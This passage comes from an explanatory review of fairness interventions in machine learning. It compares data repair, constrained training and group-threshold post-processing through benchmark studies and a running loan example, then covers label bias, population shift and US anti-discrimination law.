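Another test used COMPAS training data with deliberate errors, such as swapping people's ages with their numbers of prior convictions. The errors affected half of the black defendants and 10% of the others. Most repaired and constrained models lost 5–10% of their accuracy. The loss of fairness depended more on which fairness measure a method targeted than on whether it repaired the data or constrained training. Methods that equalized favourable predictions typically stayed within 5% of their previous fairness score, while those that equalized error rates lost 8–20%.

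Results varied little between random training samples, but Oldfield and colleagues warn that different ways of removing outliers or splitting the data can substantially change reported performance. Even if a method is stable within one study, its results may not be comparable with those from another study that prepared the same data differently.

### Group thresholds on the most accurate model

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared data repair and constrained learning with post-processing. They trained about 11,000 models, and none had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than they could get by taking the most accurate model and setting a separate threshold for each group. Hardt had helped introduce this form of post-processing in 2016, and many later papers reported improving on it. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted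 those papers' comparisons.

The first mistake is comparing methods that allow different amounts of disparity. Post-processing usually aims for exact equality, while repaired and constrained models usually leave some disparity. On the loan data, constrained training and group thresholds both have an error of 29.2% when disparity is limited to 10 points. Thresholds set for exact parity have an error of 32.2%, so comparing them with the 10-point constrained model makes constrained training look three points better.

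To compare methods at the same limit on differences between groups, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme for equalized odds. It selects a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group from the pairs that can be achieved by using one threshold or choosing randomly between thresholds. The selected pairs minimise total error while keeping the difference between groups in each rate within the limit.

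The second error is comparing methods built on different base models. If a study compares constrained boosted trees with thresholds on a logistic regression, part of any difference comes from the trees. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with what they call unprocessing, which takes a fair model's scores and chooses the group thresholds that minimise error, ignoring disparity. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one.

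In the lender's constrained lottery, for example, the probability of approval can serve as the score. It is 1 for the high band in both groups, 4/9 for group 0's low band and 0 for group 1's low band. The most accurate thresholds approve only the high band, which restores the original rule, with its 19.6% error and 42-point gap. From there, group thresholds with a lottery at the boundary can reach every other point on the lender's frontier.

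The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task. The goal was equalized odds across four racial groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models:

- They used four ordinary learners: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression.
- The repairs were Zemel and colleagues' learned representations and a method that removes correlations between the features and the group.
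- The constrained methods were exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with fairness constraints.
- Each of the 20 resulting combinations had 50 randomly chosen settings.

The researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models, selected the one most accurate on validation data, and applied group thresholds to it at a range of disparity limits. On separate test data, the resulting classifiers were at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The same pattern held with only two racial groups and on a health survey. Without the added thresholds, data repairs gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, while exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

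The finding agrees with theory, since a model that estimates the probability of a favourable label well already provides the information needed for the optimal fair rule. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that group thresholds are close to optimal for equalized odds when the model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error. Other researchers have constructed examples where thresholds do worse, but Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of this in their data.

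In three of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing still came from a fairness method, twice from the correlation-removing repair and once from grid search. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to more accurate scores, not to a better way of reducing disparity, and suggest that the extra computation may be one reason the scores were more accurate.

The most important condition is access to each person's group at the time of the decision. Without it, the lender's error at a 10-point limit rose from 29.2% to 41.2%. A developer who cannot use the group cannot apply the winning method, and the experiment doesn't show which alternative would be best.

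The evidence against data repair is also narrower than the evidence against constrained training. Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing, relabelling or optimised repair. The two repairs they tested weaken the link between features and group, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, so these repairs may have performed poorly partly because they targeted the wrong criterion. All the data were tabular, and results may differ for images and text.

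Choosing the base model by accuracy alone can also miss the better model. Splitting group 0's low band in two left the lender's unconstrained error unchanged but lowered the error at parity, so the two models would have tied on accuracy. Their squared errors would differ because squared error measures the quality of the probabilities.

### How the output and the label change the ranking

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared four repairs, five constrained methods, and Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, all with neural networks. They argue that a benchmark should match the intended use in its stage of intervention, definition of the groups, fairness measure and type of output. For example, a bank that approves loans automatically needs fair decisions, while one that gives a score to a human officer may need fair scores.

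The ranking of methods depended on whether Defrance and colleagues judged scores or yes-or-no decisions. In a task about public health insurance, with 1.1 million records, the unconstrained network's scores had an AUC of 81.2%. Group thresholds reduced the AUC to about 70%, because they are designed to produce decisions. A constrained method that penalises disparities in the scores did not reduce it. When the researchers judged decisions, group thresholds with the loosest limit were as accurate as the unconstrained network, at about 79%.

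Most methods failed when the groups were defined more strictly. In one test that covered sex, age and race at once, no group's approval rate could differ from the overall rate by more than 30% of that rate. Only group thresholds and exponentiated gradient met this limit, with accuracies of 78.3% and 72.3% respectively. The repairs failed even at their strongest settings. Repairs generally had difficulty reaching very low disparities, and in some tests learned representations reached them only with a large loss of performance.

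The results for exponentiated gradient call for caution, because the method's loss of accuracy probably comes from how it worked with this network, not from the fairness constraint. With two groups, the unconstrained network's approval rates were already within 11% of the overall rate. Tightening this to 10% should have reduced accuracy very little, yet accuracy fell from 78.8% to 72.3% with exponentiated gradient. When Cruz and Hardt tested the same insurance task, exponentiated gradient on boosted trees was among the best of the repair and constrained methods.

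Defrance and colleagues also tested what happens when the labels are biased. They used data on 856 school pupils that included both the actual outcomes and other people's predictions of those outcomes, and they trained the models on the predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the predictions, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual outcomes. The methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the actual outcomes.

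This result may not generalise because there were so few pupils, but it exposes a weakness in nearly all the other comparisons. They measure accuracy against the same kind of label that the models learned from.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Sohn and colleagues found that constrained methods had slightly better trade-offs than their own repair. This did not surprise them, because constrained training directly optimises the classifier that makes the decisions. The result is more credible because it goes against their own method. They still recommend data repair for older systems whose training nobody can modify. In the same tests, reweighing worked well with boosted trees but less well with the four other models, which supports the earlier finding that a repair's effectiveness depends on the learner.

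FairPrep, the 2025 benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, covers only data repair, so it cannot be used to rank data repair against constrained learning. Its first stage measures the gap in the labels before and after each repair, which can miss what a repair is meant to do. Feldman and colleagues' repair changes only the features, so the label gap on the Adult dataset stays at 19.5 points however much the repair might help the predictions.

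Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested fairness interventions at all three stages on synthetic data with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the released data. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The data owner adds noise to summary statistics and generates synthetic records from the noisy statistics.

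The researchers used Adult, COMPAS, Utah census records and an artificial data set, with twelve privacy levels and 20 random seeds. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on synthetic records and tested them on real ones.

Constrained training reduced disparities less but kept more accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reduced disparity moderately and stayed close to the accuracy of ordinary training on the synthetic data, while grid search had little effect. Reweighing reduced the gap in approval rates more reliably but lost some accuracy. Learned representations often brought disparities close to zero but lost much more accuracy. They also occasionally failed on COMPAS because one of the two classes disappeared. Post-processing had the best overall trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

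Across all methods and settings, the interventions reduced the gap in true positive rates by an average of 11.9 points and the gap in approval rates by 8.8 points. But the accuracy gap between groups grew by 2 points, so a fairness method can improve the measures it targets while worsening another.

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy and disparity into one score, where lower is better:

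score = √(½(1 − utility)² + ½(disparity)²).

Utility, or predictive performance, is measured by either accuracy or the F1 score, and disparity is the gap in either approval rates or true positive rates. Each setting compares the best method from each stage. Post-processing beat data repair in 73% of comparisons and constrained training in 79%. Its average lead was 0.020 over data repair and 0.029 over constrained training, so data repair scored about 0.01 better than constrained training on average.

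That small lead is weak evidence for data repair. The repair stage had three methods to choose from and the constrained stage had two, so repair had an extra chance of a good score. The score also favours a particular compromise between accuracy and disparity. Take three of the lender's rules that are all on the frontier:

| Gap in approval rates | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 points | 19.6% | 0.33 |
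| 10 points | 29.2% | 0.22 |
| 0 points | 32.2% | 0.23 |

All three rules are equally efficient, because each has the lowest possible error for its gap. The scores differ only because the formula assigns a value to each point of disparity. A cautious method will score badly under this formula even if it wastes no accuracy.

Post-processing also had the advantage of using real held-out records to choose its adjustments, while the other methods learned only from synthetic data. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with privacy-protected records for this step, post-processing still had the best trade-offs. They also tuned the constrained methods, which improved some results but did not change the overall ranking.

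### Why the results disagree

Findings differ most on post-processing, which includes group thresholds. Islam and colleagues found it less accurate than intervening before or during training, whereas Cruz and Hardt found no method that outperformed it. Islam and colleagues used logistic regression as the base for post-processing and compared methods at whatever disparity each one reached. The loan example shows that unequal disparity limits alone can create a three-point difference in accuracy, which is within the 2–5% that Islam and colleagues reported.

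The data also differ in quality. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS and the German credit data, two of the three data sets that Islam and colleagues used. They cite measurement bias in COMPAS and leakage, where the features reveal information about the label. The German data contain only 1,000 records, from 1973–1975. Islam and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute, but the way the data are coded makes it impossible to reliably determine each person's sex.

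The evidence leans towards constrained training over data repair when a developer has to meet a specific limit on disparity. Agarwal and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues both found that constrained training gave better trade-offs, and Cruz and Hardt found the same for the repairs they tested. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found the opposite, but their ranking depends on how their score weighs accuracy against disparity, and they mostly used default settings for the learners. Simple reweighing is still a reasonable alternative because it is fast and often efficient, but its fixed weights don't let the developer choose how much disparity remains.

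The table shows how far the five broadest comparisons made conditions equal.

| Study | Base model | Permitted disparity | Fairness measure | Group at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Same learners | Varied for constrained training; one result per repair | Demographic parity when repairs took part | Available to every method |
| Islam and colleagues | Logistic regression for repairs and post-processing; constrained methods had their own learners | Not matched | Each method had its own target | Some methods discarded it |
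| Cruz and Hardt | Matched by unprocessing | Matched | Equalized odds, though the repairs had other targets | Required for thresholds |
| Defrance and colleagues | Neural networks | Same limits for all methods | Reported separately; not every method could target each one | Required for thresholds |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Same three learners | Not matched; combined into a score | Equal opportunity and demographic parity in the combined score | Required for post-processing |

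## When past labels are wrong or the population changes

The lender's error rates so far measure how often a rule disagrees with the officers. If the officers refused people who would have repaid, a rule with a higher error rate may be better at identifying people who will repay.

### Accuracy against the wrong label

Suppose the officers judged everyone in group 1 correctly but wrongly refused 120 low-band members of group 0 who would have repaid. Then 240 of group 0's 400 members (60%) would repay, the same share as in group 1.

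| Rule | Gap in points | Error against officers' decisions | Error against repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the high band | 42 | 19.6% | 31.6% |
| Also approve 168 of group 0's low band by lottery | 0 | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| Also approve all of group 0's low band | −30 | 41.2% | 29.2% |

The rules' ranking reverses when we judge them by repayment instead of the officers' decisions. Approving someone from group 0's low band adds an average of 0.75 errors relative to those decisions, but removes an average of 0.08 relative to repayment, because 156 of the band's 288 members would repay.

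Parity improves accuracy only if the officers were wrong about more than 108 of the 252 people they refused in the low band. Equal repayment rates alone are not enough. If 28 of the 120 wrongly refused people were in the high band instead, only 128 people in the low band would repay, and parity would raise the error from 26.0% to 27.9%.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, ran controlled tests of this effect. They used synthetic data and data from COMPAS, treating its recorded reoffending as the truth and then corrupting the labels. They trained an ordinary classifier and three fairness methods on the corrupted labels. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when measured against those labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when measured against the true ones, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias.

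In these tests the true labels were independent of the group, which Wick and colleagues achieved in COMPAS by dropping some records. When they kept the original differences between the COMPAS groups, fairness reduced accuracy even against the true labels at lower levels of label bias, and improved it only when the bias was large. They say their conclusions don't apply where the assumption of equal groups fails. Defrance and colleagues found a similar reversal with real labels in a test on 856 pupils, but even the pupils' actual outcomes may contain some bias.

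### Is the trade-off real?

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if accuracy measurements encode past unfairness, the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is between fairness and unfairness, which is a tautology. Poe and Elmestari (2023) take the opposite view, arguing that the trade-off between statistically accurate outcomes and similar outcomes across groups is an independent, external constraint, and that much work on fair machine learning is based on a failure to recognize this.

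Both sides have a point because they make different comparisons. For any fixed set of labels, adding a constraint cannot lower the smallest achievable error, so there is a frontier for both the recorded labels and the true labels. In the table above, the most accurate rule for predicting repayment has a 30-point gap in group 0's favour, and closing that gap raises the error from 29.2% to 30.2%.

But a lender that minimises disagreement with the officers never finds that rule. It starts from the rule with a 31.6% error, and adding the fairness constraint then improves accuracy. Whether this happens for a real lender depends on how many mistakes its officers made and about whom, so we can't answer that question in general.

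### Recovering the true rule with equal opportunity

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, identify conditions under which a fairness constraint fully corrects for biased records. They assume that the most accurate rule approves the same share of both groups and has the same error rate e in both, with the errors falling at random. Bias then enters the disadvantaged group's training data in two ways:

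- Under-representation: only a share k₊ of the people with favourable true labels, and a share k₋ of those with unfavourable ones, stay in the data.
- Mislabelling: a share m of the remaining favourable labels become unfavourable.

A new example has 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0. The best rule approves half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. No records are lost, but half of group 0's favourable labels become unfavourable. Each entry gives group 0's favourable labels, then its unfavourable ones.

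| Group 0 | True labels | Training labels |
|---|---|---|
| People the best rule approves | 160 / 40 | 80 / 120 |
| People the best rule refuses | 40 / 160 | 20 / 180 |

An ordinary learner now refuses everyone in group 0, because unfavourable labels are in the majority on both sides. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a learner that refuses everyone in group 0 must then refuse everyone in group 1 as well, which adds many errors. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity. Random mislabelling removes the same proportion of favourable labels from both sides, so the rule still approves 80 of the 100 people in group 0 with a favourable label, the same 80% as in group 1.

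| Classifier | Equal opportunity in training data | Errors on training labels | Errors on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | Yes | 260 | 200 |
| Best rule for group 1, refuse all of group 0 | No | 220 | 320 |
| Refuse everyone | Yes | 400 | 500 |
| Approve everyone | Yes | 600 | 500 |

The constraint raises the training error from 22% to 26% and lowers the true error from 32% to 20%. Blum and Stangl prove that, among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, the best rule has the fewest training errors if

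(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₊ − e k₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2m)k₊] > 0,

where r is group 0's share of the population. The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer training errors than refusing everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than approving everyone. In the example the left-hand sides are 0.28 and 0.68. If group 0 makes up at most a third of the population and e is below 25%, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled favourable records remain.

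Whether a fairness constraint recovers the best rule depends on the fairness measure. Equalized odds would rule out the best rule in the mislabelling example, because its false positive rate on the training labels is 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. Demographic parity can fail when a group is under-represented. Suppose half of each group's records are favourable and the best rule makes no errors. If half of group 0's favourable records then go missing, the rule approves half of group 1's records but only a third of group 0's, which violates demographic parity. Blum and Stangl therefore dismiss this measure, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which it also recovers the best rule, and the mislabelling example meets them.

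Data repair can also work. Blum and Stangl reweight group 0's favourable records until the ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels matches group 1's. In the example, each gets a weight of 3, and the learner again approves the right half of group 0. But the method can fail when both kinds of bias are present. Suppose 100 of group 0's 400 members deserve approval and the best rule makes no errors. Half the favourable labels are then changed to unfavourable, and two thirds of the truly unfavourable records disappear. The data now contain 50 favourable labels out of 200, which is the correct share of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Among the people who deserve approval, 50 have favourable labels and 50 don't, so approving them and refusing them produce the same error on the data, whereas the equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best rule.

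These results assume unlimited data and the same true share of favourable labels in both groups. If the best rule approved only a quarter of group 0, its true positive rate would be 57% there and 80% in group 1. Equal opportunity would then exclude that rule even if the labels were perfect. Sharma and Deshpande relax the assumption of uniform errors by letting the error probability vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. Their results also cover arbitrary populations if the classifier may abstain on uncertain cases. Recovery then applies to the remaining cases if the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on them. They acknowledge that such simple models of bias cannot faithfully represent historical and social biases.

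### Undoing the smallest possible bias

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) instead assumes that decision-makers tried to be accurate but were biased. In its model, the true labels are fair, and the recorded labels are the closest ones to the truth that show the observed amount of bias. "Closest" means the smallest KL divergence from the true label probabilities, averaged over people.

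Under this assumption, for demographic parity, bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label (its probability divided by that of an unfavourable label) by the same factor for everyone in a group. The developer can undo this by weighting the training examples, without changing any labels.

In the loan data, multiplying the odds of approval by 2.97 in group 0 and by 0.48 in group 1 brings both groups to a true approval share of 46.6%. Approved records therefore get a weight of 0.75 in group 0 and 0.33 in group 1, while refused records get 0.25 and 0.67. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with such weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of features. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the different mix doesn't matter.

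But the correction doesn't change the lender's rule. The inferred true approval shares are 62% and 11% in group 1's high and low bands, and 90% and 30% in group 0's. A classifier that predicts the more likely label still approves the high band and refuses the low band in both groups. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm keeps adjusting the weights and retraining until the predictions are fair. For a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions, it has to move the weights past the values that recover the true approval shares.

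In tests on five data sets with four fairness measures, the method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 combinations, compared with ordinary training, post-processing and a constrained method. This is evidence of fairness, but it doesn't show the method recovers true labels, because the tests measured error against recorded labels.

In a test with handwritten digits, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of 20% of the training images to "2" and measured accuracy against the correct labels. Ordinary training reached 88.2%, the constrained method reached 94.1%, and training with their weights reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels. However, they gave the methods the share of images that should be classified as "2" (10%), and a lender rarely knows the corresponding figure for its applicants.

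The weights also depend on the type of bias. Under-representation multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same factor, as Jiang and Nachum assume, but random mislabelling does not. If half the favourable labels become unfavourable, a true probability of 80% becomes 40%, which divides the odds by 6. A probability of 20% becomes 10%, which divides them by only 2.25, so no single factor can undo both changes.

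### Why the records cannot identify the bias

Several explanations fit the loan table exactly. The first row below assumes that group 0's labels are correct. The other three assume that the true share of favourable labels is the same in each group.

| Explanation | Truly favourable, group 0's high band | Truly favourable, group 0's low band | Best decision for group 0's low band |
|---|---|---|---|
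| The officers were right | 75% | 12.5% | Refuse |
| Five in seven favourable records are missing | 91% | 33% | Refuse |
| The officers' labels are the closest biased ones | 90% | 30% | Refuse |
| The officers wrongly refused 120 low-band applicants | 75% | 54% | Approve |

More records of the same kind would not help the lender choose among the four explanations, since all four predict the same frequencies. The records can rule out some other explanations. For example, if the officers had mislabelled half of group 0's favourable cases at random, the groups would also have equal true shares, but the 84 approvals in the high band would imply 168 truly favourable cases among 112 people, which is impossible. To choose among the four, the lender needs outside evidence, such as repayment records for a random sample of applicants whom the officers would have refused.

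### Repairing the data to match a fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, instead define the truth as what would hold in a hypothetical fair world, where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through features such as debt. Data repair then estimates the features and labels people would have in that world.

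If features and label are jointly independent of the group in the fair world, a model trained on them satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. These measures usually conflict, but here they do not because the same share of each group has favourable labels. Enforcing fairness also does not reduce accuracy when the labels come from the fair world. Leininger and colleagues tested two causal repair methods on simulated data and US mortgage records, and report that both reconciled fairness with predictive performance.

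The argument requires a correct causal diagram without cycles and no unmeasured common causes. It also requires a moral judgement about which effects of group membership are unfair. The strict version removes every effect of group membership, but Leininger and colleagues note that a developer can instead permit some causal paths, as a lender would if it accepted the credit band as legitimate.

Nobody can observe the fair world in real records, so researchers test a repair indirectly by training models on the repaired data under an increasingly strict fairness constraint. If performance stays the same, they conclude that the repair has removed the bias. But a repair that replaced every label with a coin toss would also pass, because models can't predict coin tosses better than chance with or without the constraint. The test can therefore reveal that a repair has failed, but not confirm that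 it has recovered the right labels.

Another problem arises when past discrimination has had real effects. If it left some people with more debt, a prediction that they are more likely to default may be correct, even though the cause is unjust. A lender may have good moral reasons to use fair-world labels, but whether its borrowers repay will still depend on their actual circumstances.

### When the population changes

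Even with perfect labels, the guarantees for data repair and constrained training hold only while the population stays the same. Feature repair and constrained training both led the lender to approve four in nine of group 0's low-band members, leaving a 10-point gap. If group 0's share in the high band falls from 28% to 20%, the gap rises to 14.4 points under either method.

Sometimes the training sample differs from the population from the start. In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues made favourable examples from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data but not in the test data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and a fairness penalty applied to the training data both overcorrected, producing models that were unfair to the other group. *How to be fair?* (2024) interprets the reweighing results more favourably, concluding that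 reweighing addresses selection bias but not label bias. In theory, reweighing can reverse a selection that depends only on group and label, if both groups truly have the same share of favourable labels. Wick and colleagues' training data also contained 20% label bias, so the experiment doesn't test that case on its own.

Their own method stayed close to a statistical rate of 1. Its training loss includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, calculated on unlabelled examples from the unbiased population. A lender could calculate the same penalty on this year's applicants before deciding their cases. This works for demographic parity, which doesn't use labels, but equal opportunity would require this year's labels too.

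A fairness method's results in one setting may also not hold in another. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group thresholds in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm lending, using seven independent data sources. Under a demographic parity constraint, the gap between groups shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. Much of the inconsistency in the larger gaps came from measurement, because the constraint helped in 13 of the 14 cases after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records.

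The study trained new models for each setting and simulated changes over time, so it doesn't show how much fairness a model loses when a developer moves it to a new population. It also tested only post-processing. It shows most clearly that thresholds chosen on a model's training records can fail on new ones. In the healthcare and education evaluations, the gap grew for random forests, which fit their training records almost perfectly. Choosing the thresholds on held-out records reversed both results.

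### Constraints that hold for many populations

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) show that a model that is fair on its training data can be unfair when the mix of records changes. They used Calmon and colleagues' optimised repair on COMPAS to obtain a classifier with a gap of at most 2 points on the training data. They then searched for weights on the same records that would make the classifier look unfair, and found a weighting with a gap of at least 20 points. Each feature's distribution had hardly changed, so a developer who compared features one at a time would probably have missed the shift.

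Small changes in the records' weights can create a gap between groups too. Suppose a model approves 70% of both groups, and each record's weight can rise or fall by up to 10% while the group totals stay fixed. Giving more weight to approved members of group 1 and refused members of group 0 can raise group 1's approval rate to 73% and lower group 0's to 67%, a gap of 6 points.

Mandal and colleagues build this search into training by extending Agarwal and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor. The auditor now looks for the weighting of the records that gives the learner's classifier the largest gap, and the learner adjusts to reduce that gap. As in the original game, the result is a lottery over classifiers.

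An outer loop also changes the weights used to measure error, so that the classifier performs well under the least favourable weighting. Mandal and colleagues prove that, for a chosen tolerance ε, the gap is at most 2ε under every weighting the method covers. They also prove that the error is close to the lowest possible for a classifier this robust.

As stated, the theorem covers every possible weighting of the records. Because of the worst case that Lechner and colleagues described, only a classifier that gives everyone almost the same chance of approval could meet that standard. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit how much the weights can change, and the developer has to decide which changes are plausible. The proof also uses 36n/ε² rounds, or 14.4 million for 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 5 points, while each run of the game in the experiments lasted 5 or 10 rounds.

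The method still helped in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested it on about 2,000 records from each of four data sets, restricting the weights to a range around their original values. On most data sets, as they widened the range, the fairness violation grew more slowly than with reweighing, Agarwal and colleagues' method or post-processing. The method reduced accuracy on the unweighted test data by at most 5–10%. It was generally no fairer than the others on that data, so a lender that expects its applicants to stay much the same would gain little from it.

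### When the model shapes its own data

A model's decisions also change the data that later models learn from. If the lender's rule replaces the officers and its decisions become next year's labels, the label gap grows from 30 points to 42. A new model can reproduce those labels with 100% measured accuracy. Reweighing cannot change its predictions for the low band, because the new data contain no approved low-band applicants to give more weight to.

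Using repayment as the label avoids copying old decisions, but a lender that refuses every applicant in group 0's low band collects no evidence about whether those refusals were mistakes. Approving some of these applicants at random would provide that evidence, though some would default if the officers were right.

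## Choosing an intervention and testing the finished model

The right intervention for a developer depends largely on five questions, which concern the fairness measure, the labels, control of the data and the training, permitted uses of the protected attribute, and lotteries. The order matters because an early answer can rule out methods before the developer spends time comparing them.

### Which measure must hold, and for whom

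The choice of fairness measure comes before the choice of intervention because different measures can lead to opposite changes. On the loan data, the most accurate rule with demographic parity approves 168 more members of group 0, while the most accurate rule with equal opportunity refuses 93 more members of group 1.

A developer who has to meet a stated limit, such as a gap of at most 10 points, should start with constrained training, because the limit is part of the optimisation. Reweighing and relabelling have no setting for the limit. A developer can also meet it with adjustable weights, but only by repeatedly retraining the model and measuring its predictions, which is close to constrained training.

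Often nobody has set a numerical fairness requirement. Rus, Yates and de Rijke, in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, note that constrained methods need a definition of fairness to optimise, and that European law gives no exact minimum. This favours data repair less than it seems to, because a repair also has a definition built in, usually independence between the group and the labels or features. A developer who doesn't choose a definition gets the built-in one.

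Software documentation is little help here. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked 20 implementations of fairness methods in five toolkits for *BiMi Sheets*. The documentation plainly stated what fairness guarantee the method offers, if any, for only five of them. Working this out required advanced knowledge for another ten, and they found no information for the remaining five, which included reweighing and Calmon and colleagues' optimised repair.

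The developer also has to specify which groups the limit covers. A limit that covers sex, age and race together is much harder to meet than one for sex alone. In the strictest such test described earlier, exponentiated gradient met the limit, but every data repair failed.

### Whether the labels can be trusted

If the label records an outcome that matters in itself, such as repayment, the developer can use any of the fairness measures. If it records officers' decisions, equal opportunity protects only the people the officers approved, unless the developer can say how the labels went wrong. If labels are wrong at random within one group, constrained training with equal opportunity is the better choice, under the conditions of Blum and Stangl's proof. Relabelling makes sense only if someone can tell which labels are wrong. Without any account of the errors, there is no good reason to expect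 either method to correct for them, and demographic parity has the advantage of not using the label.

Better labels may help more than a better method, but they take time to collect. In the earlier example where the officers wrongly refused 120 people, 54% of group 0's low band would have repaid. A lender that made 100 trial loans in that band would know the repayment rate only to within about 10 points, so it could not tell whether approving or refusing the band was more accurate. It would need about 550 loans to narrow the margin to the 4 points that separate 54% from 50%.

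### Who controls the data and who trains the model

Data repair suits an organisation that publishes records for others to use. The organisation cannot constrain models it never sees, but it can transform the features so that no model trained on them alone can have a large demographic parity gap. Repair also suits a lender with a fixed training system, such as an older product that accepts a file of records and returns a scoring model. If the product does not accept weights, the lender can still use resampling, relabelling or feature repair.

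An organisation that owns the model and has to meet a limit on disparity should normally constrain the training. It can then choose how much disparity to allow, and in most of the experiments described earlier, constrained training also lost less accuracy. A lender that buys finished scores controls neither the data nor the training, so it can only set thresholds. Setting a different threshold for each group requires knowing each applicant's group.

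### Where the protected attribute may be used

This question usually has the largest effect on accuracy.

| Group membership available | Main options | Lender's lowest error at a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| In training and at prediction | Group thresholds, feature repair, constrained training with the group as an input | 29.2% |
| In training only | Reweighing, relabelling, constrained training without the group as an input | 41.2% |
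| Neither | No direct way to correct or measure the gap | Unknown |

Some learned representations also belong in the middle row. Rus and colleagues tested them on rankings of job candidates, without using gender when ranking new people. Zemel and colleagues' method raised the under-represented gender's share of the top ten from 20% to 26% on online biographies, and from 30% to 32% on profiles from a job network. A post-processing method that set a minimum share for that gender reached 33% and 38%. The repair helped, but the developer could not set the size of the improvement.

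### What US law leaves open

Under US law, a developer may have to take the protected attribute into account to avoid a disparate impact, but doing so can itself count as disparate treatment. New Haven faced this conflict when white candidates outperformed minority candidates on a firefighters' promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, but in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself unlawful disparate treatment. The Court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

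Federal agencies have since moved against disparate impact. The CFPB rule removed it from credit law, but the statute still bars discrimination by race, sex and other attributes in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The plaintiffs challenging the rule did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the rule binds lenders unless the court sets it aside. The rule also narrows an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. According to the CFPB's summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the characteristic that participants share.

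The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, wrote the opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines. One reason the Justice Department gave was that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not bind Congress or the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law are still possible. For lenders, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules.

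A US lender would therefore find it hard to defend separate thresholds by race or sex, or a feature repair that looks up each applicant's group. Using the group only in training is safer, and data repair and constrained training are largely similar in this respect.

The law on race-neutral policies is also unsettled. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to middle school admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The policy does not use race, but parents say the district designed it to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral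 policy discriminates intentionally.

The case concerns a public school district, so the ruling may not apply to private lenders. But a similar question arises when a model does not take race as an input but is trained to keep the racial gap within a limit. The parents' lawyers object that a government could "set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry into its intent. If that argument succeeds, an explicit numerical limit in the training code may be harder to defend than a general repair of the records.

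### What EU law requires and permits

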